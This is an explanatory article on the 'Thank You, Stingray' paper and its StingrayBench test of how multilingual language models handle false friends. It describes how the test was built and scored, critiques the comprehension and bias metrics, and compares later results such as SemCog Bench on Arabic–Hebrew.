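# "Thank You, Stingray": Samuel Cahyawijaya and co-authors on false friends and multilingual language models

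## What is a false friend, and why test language models on it?

In Indonesian, *selamat pagi* means "good morning". A Tagalog speaker may read it as "thank you, stingray", since *salamat* is Tagalog for "thank you" and *pagi* is Tagalog for the fish. *Pagi* is a false friend, a word that looks the same or nearly the same in two languages but has a different meaning in each. A well-known example in English and German is *gift*, which means "poison" in German.

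A 2024 paper on large language models takes its title from this misread greeting. These models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from huge amounts of text, and many work in dozens of languages. In *Thank You, Stingray*, Cahyawijaya, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue that multilingual models cannot yet tell apart the meanings of words that look alike in two languages. Their evidence comes from StingrayBench, a test of 705 items in four language pairs. Most models of the time did well on words that have the same meaning in both languages but scored close to chance on false friends.

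### Shared looks, shared meaning, shared ancestry

The term "cognate" is confusing because it has two uses. Historical linguists call two words cognates when both descend from the same word in an earlier language, and they look for regular sound correspondences to establish this. Malay *baru* and Tagalog *bago*, which both mean "new", are cognates in this sense. The Malay word has an *r* where the Tagalog word has a *g*, and the same correspondence links Malay *bibir*, "lip", to Tagalog *bibig*, "mouth". These are also cognates, although they no longer mean the same thing.

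Cahyawijaya and colleagues explain this usage and then adopt another for their test. They call words "true cognates" if they look alike in two languages and mean the same thing, whatever their history. Indonesian *aku* and Tagalog *ako*, which both mean "I", qualify. Strictly, English *dog* and the word *dog* in Mbabaram, an Australian language, would also qualify, because they have the same meaning, even though their resemblance is a coincidence.

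False friends may or may not share an ancestor. *Polisi* means "police" in Indonesian, which took the word from Dutch *politie*, and "policy" in Malay, which took it from English. The paper presents this as a pair with different ancestors, which is right for the immediate sources, but the Dutch and English words both go back to Latin *politia*. German *Gift* and English *gift* are plainly related, since both come from the verb for giving. The test can ignore ancestry and sort words by form and meaning alone, because a word's history doesn't help a reader tell whether a Malay sentence is about the police or a policy.

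Some words are partial cognates, which share one meaning in two languages but have a further meaning in only one of them. *Pelatih*, for example, means "trainer" in both Indonesian and Malay, but in Malay it can also mean "trainee". Partial cognates are common. For *Challenge Dataset of Cognates and False Friend Pairs from Indian Languages*, Kanojia, Kulkarni and colleagues (2020) worked through a dictionary of cognates with a lexicographer and set aside 535 of its 1,556 sets, about a third, as only partial. Partial cognates are also awkward to test, because a sentence about a trainer is fine in both languages. Only the "trainee" sentence can show whether a model is treating Malay as if it were Indonesian.

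### The authors and the paper's history

When the preprint came out in October 2024, Samuel Cahyawijaya was at the AI company Cohere, Ruochen Zhang at Brown University, and Jan Christian Blaise Cruz and Alham Fikri Aji at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi. Elisa Gilbert was at the University of Tübingen and Hiroki Nomoto at Tokyo University of Foreign Studies. Holy Lovenia listed two research communities, IndoNLP and SEACrowd, as affiliations. Six of the seven authors, all but Gilbert, belonged to SEACrowd, which works on Southeast Asian languages.

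The paper was published in April 2025 in the Findings volume of NAACL, a large computational linguistics conference. The preprint's title ends in "Cross-Lingual Word Sense". The published version (Cahyawijaya, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) changed this to "Word Senses" and moved Cruz ahead of Lovenia in the author order. The title also includes the phrase "Multilingual Large Language Models Can Not (Yet) Disambiguate". Zhang, Cahyawijaya, Cruz, Aji and a fifth author had used "(Yet)" in a similar way in the title of a 2023 paper on mixing languages within a text, *Multilingual Large Language Models Are Not (Yet) Code-Switchers*.

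Most of Cahyawijaya's work concerns languages that AI developers have tended to neglect. Before StingrayBench, he led the development of NusaWrites, a collection of texts in underrepresented languages, and Cendol, a family of models for Indonesian and other languages of Indonesia. StingrayBench has a similar focus, since three of its seven languages are Indonesian, Malay and Tagalog.

### From one language to two

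Working out which meaning of a word a writer intends is an old problem in computing. Roberto Navigli of Sapienza University of Rome, in a survey of the field, traces it to the earliest proposals for machine translation, the most famous of them a 1949 memorandum by Warren Weaver. The usual name for the task is word sense disambiguation. In the standard version, as Zhou, Rezaee and colleagues (2026), in *WiC is Not WSD*, set it out, a system receives a word $w$, a context $c$ and a dictionary's list of candidate senses $S(w)$, and has to pick the most probable sense:

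$$s^* = \operatorname*{argmax}_{s \in S(w)} P(s \mid w, c)$$

By Navigli's account the leading commercial models now do this about as well as specialised systems, with some systematic weaknesses.

The list of senses is a weak point of the method, because dictionaries differ in how finely they divide a word's meanings. WordNet, a standard lexical database of English, has more than 40 senses for the verb *run*. *WiC* (Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados, 2018) therefore does not use a list. In its Word-in-Context task, a system gets two sentences that contain the same word and must decide whether the word has the same meaning in both. The right answer is no for *bed* in a sentence about a river and a sentence about sleeping, and yes for *window* in "a two-hour window of clear weather" and a sentence about having time to catch thieves. Human annotators, who saw no dictionary, gave the expected answer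 on 80% of the items they checked. Guessing would get 50%, and the best model at the time got 65.5%.

Even without a list of senses, it is still hard to decide where one meaning stops and the next begins. Zhou and colleagues tested six open models on a version of the task with broad sense distinctions and got an average accuracy of 74.9%. The average rose to 81.0% when the prompt listed the candidate senses. Some of that gain may come from the extra information in the list, but many of the errors came from models drawing finer distinctions than the annotators had. For example, one model separated a social club from a club that takes administrative decisions.

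False friends mostly avoid this problem. A morning and a stingray are clearly different things, so a wrong answer is harder to attribute to disagreement about word senses. Pairs with related meanings, such as "lip" and "mouth", would be less clear-cut.

The original Word-in-Context task covered only English. Alessandro Raganato and colleagues extended it to a dozen languages in *XL-WiC* (2020), but both sentences in each pair were still in the same language. A reader of such a pair can only use the surrounding words to work out what the target word means. When the sentences are in different languages, the language is also evidence, and it settles the meaning of a false friend. In Tagalog, *pagi* is a stingray even if every other word in the sentence suggests the time of day. A model that has seen the spelling far more often in Indonesian must still use the Tagalog meaning.

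To test whether models recognize false friends, StingrayBench places the same word in parallel sentences, one in each language. If the word is a false friend, only one of the two sentences makes sense.

### Why the authors wanted such a test

Cahyawijaya and colleagues complain that most multilingual tests reuse the tasks from English tests, and that many are direct translations. Belebele, one of the tests they cite, has parallel reading-comprehension questions in 122 language variants. A high score on such a test is good evidence that a model can do the task in that language, but weaker evidence that it can interpret each word correctly. Even if it misreads a word, it can often find the right answer from names, numbers and the rest of the passage. A text translated from English will also contain a Malay–Indonesian false friend only by chance.

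The other part of the motive came from one co-author's earlier work. In 2023 Hiroki Nomoto reported that ChatGPT often answered Malay questions in Indonesian. *Masalah teknologi dan isu sosial berkaitan penggunaan ChatGPT dalam bahasa Melayu* (Nomoto, Moeljadi and Farhan Athirah Abdul Razak, 2024) expands on this study for readers in Malaysia. It describes a test of the free version of ChatGPT from early May 2023, using 100 Malay prompts on subjects from science to religion. Sixty-six replies were in Indonesian, 31 were in Malay, and three mixed the two. One of the Indonesian replies was to a prompt asking how Malay differs from Indonesian.

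ChatGPT answered only about a third of Malay prompts in Malay, and mistaking Malay for Indonesian does not fully explain this. The two languages are very close, and one estimate that Nomoto and colleagues cite puts the difference in vocabulary at around 10%. They asked ChatGPT to identify the language of 600 sentences from news, Wikinews-style articles and fiction, half of them Malay and half Indonesian. Its best F1 score, a measure that combines missed Malay sentences with false alarms, was 0.79, against 0.91 and 0.92 for two native speakers. But with a prompt that named no candidate languages, it recognised 84% of the Malay sentences as Malay.

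They compared the pattern with ChatGPT's replies to prompts in Javanese and concluded that the system behaved as if Malay were a non-standard variety of Indonesian. An imbalance in training text may partly explain this. According to published word counts, the training data for GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, contained about 117 million words of Indonesian, 13 million of Malay and 181 billion of English.

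ChatGPT has run on many different models since May 2023, so the figure of 66 in 100 should not be applied to any of them. Cahyawijaya and colleagues use the term "language-selection bias" for a model's tendency to read or answer in a language it favours instead of the one the user is using. Drawing on Nomoto's results, they hypothesise that this bias is tied to a lack of understanding of word meaning. The results do not establish that tie, because they concern the language of the reply, and ChatGPT could often identify the language it then failed to use. But they do suggest that if a model treats Malay as a kind of Indonesian, it should take Malay *polisi* ("policy") to mean "police", and a Malay sentence about government policy should expose the mistake.

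### How new was the test?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions for comparing models, and "Thank You, Stingray" describes StingrayBench as "the first benchmark for measuring cross-lingual semantic understanding in LLMs". That claim is too broad as worded.

Lists of false friends are much older. *False-Friend Detection and Entity Matching via Unsupervised Transliteration* (2016) used published lists of 541 French–English and 217 Spanish–English false friends, the French one from 2005. *A Computational Approach to Measuring the Semantic Divergence of Cognates* (2020) used a Spanish–Portuguese collection of 372 false friends and 338 true cognates. The Indian-language dataset from the same year is far larger than either. Kanojia and colleagues paired Hindi with 11 other languages and searched linked dictionaries for words with the same spelling but no meaning in common. Two lexicographers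 then checked the candidates for each pair, leaving about 33,000 false friends across the 11 lists. One is *shikshA*, which means "education" in Hindi and "punishment" in Marathi.

The makers of these collections wanted programs that could decide whether two words, shown without context, were false friends, in order to help language learners or machine translation. The lists alone are not enough to test whether a program can use that knowledge when one of the words appears in a sentence.

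Two tests from 2021 are harder to reconcile with the word "first", because they did compare word meanings in context across languages. Martelli, Kalach and colleagues (2021), in *SemEval-2021 Task 2*, paired an English sentence with one in Arabic, Chinese, French or Russian and asked whether an English word and its counterpart meant the same. One item pairs *light* in "solar light" with a Russian expression for taking something into account, like the English "in light of". Liu, Ponti and colleagues (2021), in *AM2iCo*, covered 14 languages, including Indonesian, each paired with English. In one example, the English sentence is about a temple of the god Apollo and the Chinese sentence is about the Apollo spacecraft. The *Thank You, Stingray* preprint cites neither test, and describes the Word-in-Context task as one that compares contexts "in the same language".

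Neither 2021 test, however, chose its words because they look alike, and every cross-lingual pair in both tests includes English, whereas three of the four language pairs in StingrayBench do not. Liu and colleagues also tested an earlier type of model, which turns text into numerical representations and needs a separate classifier to produce an answer. A defensible version of the claim is that StingrayBench was the first to put false friends into sentences and question a broad set of modern language models about them. Others have since built similar tests. *False Friends or Cognates?* (Vázquez Abuín, Camacho-Collados and Garcia, 2026), for example, covers Galician, Portuguese and Spanish.

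## How was StingrayBench built, and how does it score a model?

The item for *pagi* began with an Indonesian speaker, who wrote *Pagi ini saya begitu senang* and translated it into English as "This morning, I feel so happy". A Tagalog speaker then translated it as *Ako ay masaya ngayong umaga*, a normal Tagalog sentence in which *umaga* means "morning". Finally, the annotators replaced *umaga* with the false friend *pagi*. The result, *Ako ay masaya ngayong pagi*, means something like "Today's stingray, I feel happy".

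Cahyawijaya and colleagues built all their false-friend items with two annotators for each language pair, one native speaker of each language. One sentence in each item is a translation of the other, so a model has to detect that a word doesn't fit and can't find the right answer from the topic or from how likely the situation is.

The swap won't always produce nonsense, though. For example, if the German version of "I bought a gift for my aunt" uses *Gift*, it becomes *Ich habe ein Gift für meine Tante gekauft*, which makes sense as a sentence about buying poison. Annotators were told to aim for an odd result, so they might have rejected this invented example. But oddness is a matter of degree, and the prompts do not include a sentence's intended meaning.

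Most false friends yield two items, one for each meaning, so each language has one correct and one incorrect use of the word. In the item above, the Indonesian sentence is right and the Tagalog one is wrong. For the other item, a Tagalog speaker would write about a stingray, and the Indonesian translation would wrongly use *pagi* instead of *pari*, the Indonesian word for the fish. (*Pari* and Tagalog *pagi* are historical cognates, with the same *r*–*g* correspondence as *baru* and *bago*.)

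A partial cognate such as *pelatih* yields only one item, because only the "trainee" sentence can have a faulty partner.

Each true cognate also yields one item, because both sentences are correct and a second pair would add little. Under the guidelines for true cognates, the two annotators were to agree on an English sentence first and then translate it separately. The example in the guidelines is about an apple with many caterpillars, *Apel itu banyak ulat* in Indonesian and *Epal itu ada banyak ulat* in Malay. The words for "apple" are spelled differently, so the true cognate is presumably *ulat*, "caterpillar".

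### Which words went in

The annotators looked for words in Wiktionary's lists of false friends and in two dictionaries, from 2015 and 2016, that compare Malay and Indonesian. Some of the listed words turned out not to be false friends, so the annotators rejected them.

The lists needed checking because a listed word can still share a meaning across the two languages. Wiktionary's *Appendix:False friends between Indonesian and Standard Malay (E-I)* has separate columns for meanings that exist only in Indonesian, only in Malay, or in both. *Faedah*, for example, can mean "use" or "benefit" in both languages, but "profit" only in Indonesian. An annotator who took *faedah* from the list and wrote about the benefits of exercise would end up with a correct sentence in each language.

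Only Indonesian and Malay had enough words with identical spelling, so the authors relaxed the rule for the other pairs.

| Language pair | True cognates | False friends | Total | Spelling differences allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | 98 | 98 | 196 | Capital letters (*arm*, *Arm*), and at most one edit |
| Indonesian–Malay | 52 | 134 | 186 | None |
| Indonesian–Tagalog | 58 | 100 | 158 | One edit (*aku*, *ako*) |
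| Chinese–Japanese | 51 | 114 | 165 | Characters with a common origin (图书馆, 図書館, "library") |
| All pairs | 259 | 446 | 705 | |

An edit here means adding, removing or changing one letter.

The looser rules don't specify which language's spelling to use in the altered sentence. If a Japanese sentence contains a character that exists only in simplified Chinese, a model could reject it without knowing what the word means. The opposite problem can affect true cognates. One sample prompt includes the English sentence "I have an Arm", with the noun capitalized as in German. The expected answer is that both sentences are appropriate, but a strict reader could object to the capital.

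The test also covers fewer words than it has items. Each false friend yields at most two items, so the 446 false-friend items cover at least 223 words, and probably not many more. The 98 in English–German could cover as few as 49. Cahyawijaya and colleagues acknowledge that 150 to 200 items per language pair is small, and they combine results from two tasks to make the scores more reliable. But this only adds answers about the same words, which is less useful than adding words.

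### The two tasks

In the semantic appropriateness task, the model receives both sentences and the question "Which sentence is more semantically appropriate?" Options A and B are the two sentences, and option C is that both are appropriate. C is correct for all true cognates and no false friends. Random guessing gets one in three right.

In the usage correction task, the model sees a single sentence and a question about one word, such as "Is the usage of 'pagi' in this sentence correct?" The authors' sample answer explains that *pagi* means "stingray" in Tagalog and that the sentence needs *umaga*. But when they collected written answers, they asked only for "Yes" or "No", so the model doesn't have to correct anything, despite the task's name. A model could therefore get an item right for the wrong reason, for instance by answering "No" because of the word order. Random guessing gets half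 the items right on average. The authors expected this task to be the easier one because it has fewer options and the named word serves as a hint.

Someone who speaks only Tagalog could answer the *pagi* question. Knowing Indonesian doesn't help, and may even get in the way.

A model needs to know which language each sentence is in. The paper's sample prompts name the language in brackets after each sentence, but the template for the usage task in the main text has no place for it. Leaving it out would hardly matter for Tagalog, since the other words in the sentence identify the language, but it could change the answer for Malay. If *polisi* replaces the Malay word for "police" in a Malay sentence, and the other words are the same in Malay and Indonesian, as they often are, the result is also a correct Indonesian sentence. Without a language label, a model could reasonably answer "yes", but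 the benchmark would count that as wrong.

All the prompts are in English. The authors chose English because it is neutral between the two languages of a pair, but they concede that this does not hold for English–German. An English question about *Gift* could push a model towards the English meaning, and they don't measure that effect.

The order of the options could also matter. The authors describe options A and B as the two sentences of the pair "respectively" and don't mention shuffling them. Some language models favour a particular letter regardless of what it stands for, so if the same language always came first, a habit of answering "A" would look like a preference for that language.

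### From an answer to a mark

Cahyawijaya and colleagues tested the models zero-shot, meaning without any worked examples, and read the answers in two ways.

One way uses the probabilities that a model assigns to possible continuations of a text. For a prompt $x$ in the semantic appropriateness task, the answer is the letter with the highest probability:

$$\hat{y} = \operatorname*{argmax}_{y \in \{A, B, C\}} P(y \mid x)$$

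For the usage task, the same comparison is between the labels "yes" and "no". This method always produces an answer, even if the model would not have given one in normal conversation. It requires access to the model's probabilities, so Cahyawijaya and co-authors used it only for open models, which they could run themselves. They could not use it for GPT-4o mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI.

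The other way is to let the model write a reply. The authors added a sentence to the prompt asking for only "A, B or C" or "Yes or No", then cleaned up the replies, for example by counting "A and B" as C. They used this method with every model, and report that some models often failed to follow the instructions. They do not explain how they marked replies with no usable answer. If they marked them as wrong, a model that is bad at following instructions could score below chance whatever it knows about the words.

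### Comprehension and bias

Cahyawijaya and co-authors calculate a model's accuracy separately for the two languages of a pair, as $a_1$ and $a_2$, each between 0 and 1. Their Stingray plot shows each model as a point, with $a_1$ on the horizontal axis and $a_2$ on the vertical axis. Models that do equally well in both languages lie on the 45° diagonal.

The cognate comprehension score is the point's distance from the origin, scaled so that a perfect model gets 1:

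$$\text{comprehension} = \frac{\sqrt{a_1^2 + a_2^2}}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The cognate bias score depends on the point's angle $\theta$ from the horizontal axis:

$$\text{bias} = \frac{\theta - 45^\circ}{45^\circ}, \qquad \theta = \arctan\frac{a_2}{a_1}$$

A negative bias means that the model does better in the first language, and a positive one that it does better in the second.

If a model gets 90% right in the first language and 60% in the second, its comprehension score is $\sqrt{0.81 + 0.36}/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.76. The angle is about 33.7°, which is 11.3° below the diagonal, so the bias score is about −0.25.

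The comprehension score has a weakness. A model with accuracies of 1 and 0 gets 0.707, slightly more than a model with 0.7 in both languages, which gets 0.70. This happens because the formula squares the accuracies before averaging them. If $m$ is the average of the two accuracies and $d$ is half the gap between them, then

$$\text{comprehension}^2 = m^2 + d^2$$

So if two models have the same average, the more lopsided one gets a higher score. With the harmonic mean, a common alternative, the lopsided model would score 0 and the balanced one would still score 0.70.

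A model can get accuracies of 1 and 0 for the two languages by always choosing the Indonesian sentence in the semantic appropriateness task. It gets every false-friend item right when the Indonesian sentence is correct, and every item wrong when the Tagalog sentence is. Its comprehension score is 0.71, even though it has shown no knowledge of false friends. A model that guesses at random scores about 0.33.

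"Thank You, Stingray" mentions the 70.71% figure and points out that any improvement from there would also reduce the bias. That is correct, but the comprehension score can still mislead when used alone. The always-Indonesian model's bias score would be −1, which shows the problem, so the two scores need to be read together.

The bias score depends only on the ratio of the two accuracies, so a model with accuracies of 0.3 and 0.2 gets the same −0.25 as one with 0.9 and 0.6. At low accuracies, a few lucky answers can therefore look like a bias. With about 50 false-friend items for each language, as in Indonesian–Tagalog, a model that guesses at random on the three-way question would score about 0.15 away from zero on average. "Thank You, Stingray" also drops the plus or minus sign in its main chart of bias, so the chart shows the size of each bias but not its direction.

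### Which language gets credit for "both"?

Splitting accuracy by language is simple in the usage task, where each question is about one sentence in one language. It is harder for true cognates in the semantic appropriateness task, because the correct answer is that both sentences are appropriate, and that answer belongs to neither language. Cahyawijaya and colleagues refer only to "per-language accuracy" and do not explain in the preprint how they divide these answers.

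If a correct "both" on a true cognate counts once for each language and any other answer counts for neither, the two accuracies are always equal and the bias is always zero. "Thank You, Stingray" includes a chart of bias on true cognates for this task, which would be pointless under that rule, so Cahyawijaya and co-authors probably used another. They might, for example, have counted the answer "A" as right for the first language and wrong for the second. Other researchers can try different rules, since the team released its evaluation code and put the items on the *StingrayBench* page of Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data.

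### What would a good score be?

When a model is equally accurate in both languages, its comprehension score equals its accuracy. Random guessing therefore scores about 0.33 on the semantic appropriateness task and 0.50 on the usage task. The main charts in "Thank You, Stingray" average the two tasks, so random guessing would score about 0.42 there.

The preprint has no human baseline, so it is less clear what a competent human would score. A perfect score may not be realistic, since people fell well short of one even on the English-only Word-in-Context task. A human baseline for the three-way question would require people who read both languages, and the authors say they had difficulty finding annotators.

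They also give no figure for agreement between annotators, which they could have measured by asking a second native speaker of each language to judge the sentences without seeing the intended answers. A second Tagalog speaker probably wouldn't dispute the stingray example, but a second Malay speaker might well accept a few of the sentences that the benchmark counts as wrong, because many Indonesian and Malay words share some of their meanings.

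## What did the 2024 results show, and do they support the paper's title?

The results support a narrower claim than the title makes. Most of the models that Cahyawijaya and colleagues tested did badly on false friends, but a tendency to accept any sentence could explain part of the pattern, and the test did not include the strongest models of the time.

"Thank You, Stingray" tests 34 models, ranging from 0.3 billion to 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. GPT-4o mini is the only closed model. The newest models, such as Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5, came out in September 2024, a month before the preprint, while BLOOMZ and mT0 date from 2022. The full-size GPT-4o was already available but was not tested.

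Many of the 34 models are not multilingual in the sense the title suggests. According to the paper's table, ChatGLM2 and Yi-1.5 officially support only English and Chinese, and Phi-3 only English. Nineteen models support both English and German, and 15 support both Chinese and Japanese. Only ten support Indonesian and Malay, and the same ten support Tagalog. Models do learn languages that their makers don't list, because web text contains many languages. Still, a failure on Malay false friends is less surprising in a model whose makers don't claim it supports Malay.

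### High scores on true cognates, low scores on false friends

On true cognates, several models had an average comprehension score of 0.90 or more: Aya-23 (35 billion parameters), ChatGLM2, Phi-3 Small, Qwen 2.5, Yi-1.5 (34 billion) and GPT-4o mini. On false friends, most models scored close to random guessing, which is about 0.42 when the two tasks are averaged. The paper gives the false-friend scores only in charts.

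On true cognates, the smallest versions of BLOOMZ, mT0 and Qwen 2.5 scored low and were strongly biased towards one language, while the larger versions scored higher and were less biased. Larger models also tended to do somewhat better on false friends, except in Indonesian–Malay, where the authors saw no such trend.

Cahyawijaya and colleagues conclude from the first result that most models understand true cognates, but the test can't establish this because its true-cognate items contain no wrong sentences. The right answer is always "both" in the semantic appropriateness task and always "yes" in the usage correction task. To show understanding, a model would also have to reject sentences in which a true cognate doesn't fit, such as one about eating soup with a caterpillar.

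### Could a habit of agreeing explain the contrast?

People who answer surveys tend to agree with a statement whatever its content, which researchers call acquiescence bias. The equivalent on StingrayBench would be a tendency to answer "both" or "yes" whatever the sentences contain. The authors do not test for it, but the answer key is enough to work out how such a model would score:

| Way of answering | True cognates, three-way | True cognates, yes/no | False friends, three-way | False friends, yes/no |
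|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses at random | 33% | 50% | 33% | 50% |
| Always accepts | 100% | 100% | 0% | 50% |

A model that always accepts would therefore score very well on true cognates and very badly on false friends, regardless of the input. The paper reports roughly this contrast.

ChatGLM2 and Phi-3 Small strengthen the suspicion. Both averaged 0.90 or more on true cognates across the four language pairs. Yet ChatGLM2 officially supports only one language in English–German, one in Chinese–Japanese, and neither language in the two Indonesian pairs. Phi-3 Small officially supports only English, so it supports neither language in three of the four pairs. Both models may have seen some text in the other languages, but a tendency to accept is a simpler explanation for their high scores than good knowledge of languages such as Tagalog.

 

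The habit can't be the whole story, though. A model that accepted everything would average 25% on false friends, well below the 42% for random guessing, and the authors describe most models as close to random. Suppose instead that a model knows a share $k$ of the false friends and accepts everything else. It gets $k$ of the three-way items right and $(1+k)/2$ of the yes/no items, so its average is

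$$\frac{1}{2}\left(k + \frac{1+k}{2}\right) = \frac{1+3k}{4}$$

This equals the chance level of 5/12 when $k$ is 2/9. A model could therefore know roughly one false friend in five, score 100% on true cognates and still score at chance on false friends. Such a score is poor, but it doesn't show that the model knows no false friends.

The two tasks need separate scores to tell these cases apart. On false friends, a model that guesses would score about 33% on the three-way question, and one that habitually accepts sentences would score close to 0%. Both would score about 50% on the yes/no question. The preprint's appendix plots the tasks separately (though it labels both of the overall plots "usage correctness"), but the authors don't discuss the difference or report how often each model answered "both". The yes/no task is the fairer test of the title, since always answering "yes" scores no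 better than guessing. For the open models, an even better test would be to compare the probability of "yes" after the correct sentence with its probability after the faulty one, which would cancel out a general bias towards either answer.

There is also evidence against assuming that models tend to answer "yes". In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) gave five models questions about legal texts, first as a neutral choice between two options and then as a yes/no question. In English, the yes/no wording raised the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%. Four of the five models also answered "no" more often when asked whether they disagreed, even though "no" then meant that they agreed. Braun found no clear pattern in German or Polish.

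One of those five models, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, is also in the StingrayBench test, so a leaning towards "no" may have lowered some true-cognate scores. The models that averaged 0.90 or more can't have had this leaning. An average that high over two tasks requires at least 0.80 on each, so they said "yes" to most correct sentences. A separate tendency, to answer "both" on the three-way question, has turned up elsewhere. In *When Similar Means Different*, Liang, Abo Mokh and Alhafni (2026) found that the best model on a similar Arabic–Hebrew task mostly chose "both" when it got a false friend wrong.

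A model could answer "both" because it misreads a word or because it tends to agree, and the three-way question can't distinguish between the two. For example, a model that reads Tagalog *pagi* as "morning" should answer "both" to the "I feel so happy" item, since both sentences make sense under that reading.

### Why were some language pairs easier?

Most models did best on English–German false friends, including GPT-4o mini, Yi-1.5 (34 billion parameters), Aya-23 (35 billion) and the two largest Qwen 2.5 models. This fits poorly with the paper's title, which says models "can not" do the task.

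Cahyawijaya and colleagues take the result as a sign that most multilingual models are still centred on English, which supplies most of their training text. That may be right, but German also has a great deal of text online, more of the models officially support this pair than any other, and the questions were in English. Capital letters may also have helped. German nouns have them and English nouns usually don't, so a swapped word could look wrong regardless of its meaning.

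Models tended to do better on Indonesian–Tagalog than on Indonesian–Malay, although they had probably seen less Tagalog than Malay in training. In mC4, a large multilingual collection of web text, 0.21% is Malay and 0.03% is Tagalog. The training text of PaLM, a Google model that was not in the test, had 212 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of Malay and 175 million of Tagalog. The Aya dataset, a collection of example instructions and answers, is about 4% Malay and less than 1% Filipino, the standardised national language based on Tagalog.

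Cahyawijaya and co-authors hypothesize that similarity between languages makes false friends harder for models. Indonesian and Malay belong to the same small branch of the Austronesian family and share much of their vocabulary and grammar, so the rest of the sentence does little to help a model identify the language, whereas a Tagalog sentence is easy to recognize. The hypothesis could also explain why larger models did no better on Indonesian–Malay, if more training text of the usual kind doesn't make the two languages easier to tell apart.

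Spelling is another possible explanation. Indonesian–Malay word pairs had to be spelled identically, but Indonesian–Tagalog pairs could differ by one letter. If an annotator used the Indonesian spelling in the Tagalog sentence, it might not be a Tagalog word, and a model could reject it as a misspelling. Even if the Tagalog spelling was correct, a one-letter difference means a model has to learn two words with different meanings rather than one word with two meanings.

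Research on interlingual homographs, words with the same spelling but different meanings in two languages, offers some support for this. *Multilingual LLMs Struggle to Link Orthography and Semantics in Bilingual Word Processing* (2025) reports that models often did worse than chance at telling such words apart, and attributes this to a heavy reliance on spelling. The study paired English with other languages, so identical spelling seems to cause trouble even when the languages are easy to distinguish, though similarity between languages could still have an additional effect.

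A third possibility is that some Indonesian–Malay items have debatable answers because the words' meanings overlap. Errors in the answer key would limit the scores of models of every size, which would also produce the flat trend.

Cahyawijaya and co-authors go beyond their hypothesis when they write that they "can conclude" that false friends are much harder in very similar languages. Only one of their four language pairs is this close, and it is also the only pair with a strict spelling rule, so the results can't show whether similarity or spelling is the cause. Anyone with the published items could begin to separate the two by scoring the identically spelled Indonesian–Tagalog words, such as *pagi*, on their own. If models did as badly on those as on the Indonesian–Malay words, spelling would be the more likely cause.

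### Did the models favour the bigger language?

In the preprint's abstract, Cahyawijaya and colleagues write that models "tend to be biased toward higher-resource languages", meaning those with more text available for training. The published 2025 version has the same sentence. The results in the body of the preprint are more mixed.

On true cognates, the largest mT0 model and Cendol mT5 XL leaned strongly towards English, Indonesian and Chinese, the higher-resource languages of their pairs. But the Llama 3 models, BLOOMZ and the small mT0 leaned strongly towards the lower-resource languages. On false friends, "Thank You, Stingray" reports low bias for all models. Cahyawijaya and his co-authors say they don't know why models of different sizes in the same family lean in different directions.

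BLOOMZ is the oddest case. It officially supports English, Chinese and Indonesian, so it supports only the higher-resource language in each pair. A bias towards German, Japanese, Malay and Tagalog would mean that it did better in the languages it wasn't built for. The score was more likely measuring something other than comprehension.

A preference for one answer letter could produce this pattern if the options followed the order in which the authors name the languages, with the higher-resource one first in all four pairs. Models that tended to answer "A" would then favor the higher-resource language, and those that tended to answer "B" the lower-resource one. This is only a conjecture. It assumes that a language gets credit when a model picks its sentence, and the one full sample prompt in the preprint uses the reverse order, with German before English. The released evaluation code should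 show what order the authors used.

The low bias on false friends is also hard to reconcile with the original suspicion of Cahyawijaya and his co-authors that models misread words in the smaller language by giving them their meaning in the larger one. A reader who gave every word its Indonesian meaning, even in Tagalog, would judge all the Indonesian sentences in the yes/no questions correctly and all the Tagalog ones incorrectly, accepting "today's stingray, I feel happy" and rejecting a normal sentence about the fish. This reader's bias score would be −1. If models commonly made this mistake, the false-friend results should show a similar bias.

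A model can have a low bias score and still treat two languages differently. One that output "yes" for every Indonesian sentence and "no" for every Tagalog one would be right about half the time in each language, and its bias score on false friends would be about zero.

### How precise are the scores?

The Indonesian–Tagalog part of the test has 100 false-friend items. If a model gets half of them right, the 95% margin of error is

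$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{100}} \approx 0.098$$

or about 10 percentage points either way. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 60%. For the difference between this pair and Indonesian–Malay, which has 134 items, the margin is about 13 points. Both figures are optimistic, because they treat the items as independent and most words appear in two of them. With 50 independent words instead of 100 items, the first margin would be about 14 points.

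Testing 34 models doesn't solve this problem, because they all answered questions about the same words. If the Malay words happened to be unusually hard, every model would score lower. The evidence for a difference between true cognates and false friends is stronger. Over all 446 false-friend items, the margin of error is about 5 points, far too small to explain a gap between 0.90 and roughly 0.42.

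Besides the small number of items, Cahyawijaya and co-authors list covering only four language pairs as a limitation, and they suggest adding Slovenian–Croatian and Spanish–Portuguese. Either would provide a second pair of closely related languages for testing the similarity hypothesis, and the datasets that Vázquez Abuín and colleagues built could be used for Spanish–Portuguese.

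## Do newer models still fail, and where would it matter to users?

Newer models do better on false friends, but even the best scores are below 60% on SemCog Bench, the later test most similar to StingrayBench. Liang and colleagues released it in 2026. It covers 1,858 Arabic-Hebrew word pairs and includes a three-way sentence question much like StingrayBench's. The newest dated versions tested are GPT-5.4 from March 2026 and Qwen3.6-Plus from April. As of early December 2026, there appear to be no public false-friend scores for later models.

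### Arabic and Hebrew

Arabic and Hebrew are related languages with different scripts. They share many words, some of which have come to mean different things. For example, Arabic *lahm* means "meat", while Hebrew *lehem* means "bread". SemCog Bench has 364 false friends, 858 true cognates and 636 loanwords that both languages took from elsewhere, such as the word for sushi.

Gemini, a Google model, wrote an Arabic and a Hebrew sentence for each pair, and an annotator reviewed them. For the false friends, an annotator then made the faulty sentences in the same way as for StingrayBench, which gave 728 questions. These are the scores of six of the 16 models on the sentence question, with two simple strategies for comparison:

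| Model | True cognates | False friends |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88.7% | 57.7% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 90.7% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 91.5% | 50.8% |
| GPT-4o | 94.6% | 35.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.1% | 8.1% |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 17.0% | 50.1% |
| Guesses at random | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Always answers "both" | 100% | 0% |

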